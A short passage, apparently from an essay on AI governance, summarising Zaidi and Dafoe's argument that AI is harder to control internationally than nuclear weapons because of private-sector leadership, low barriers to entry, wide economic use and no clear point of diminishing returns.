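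Zaidi and Dafoe list further differences, most of which make AI harder to control. States ran early nuclear programmes, while private companies lead in AI and would keep developing it for profit. AI also has lower barriers to entry. It is already used across the economy, so limits on it would affect far more businesses than limits on enrichment do.

They also point out that nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more stops being useful. This affects what a state gives up by accepting limits. South Korea could stop its weapons programme and rely on American bombs, which would deter an invasion just as well ten years later. A country that stopped developing advanced AI would need a partner willing to keep sharing the benefits of each new generation.
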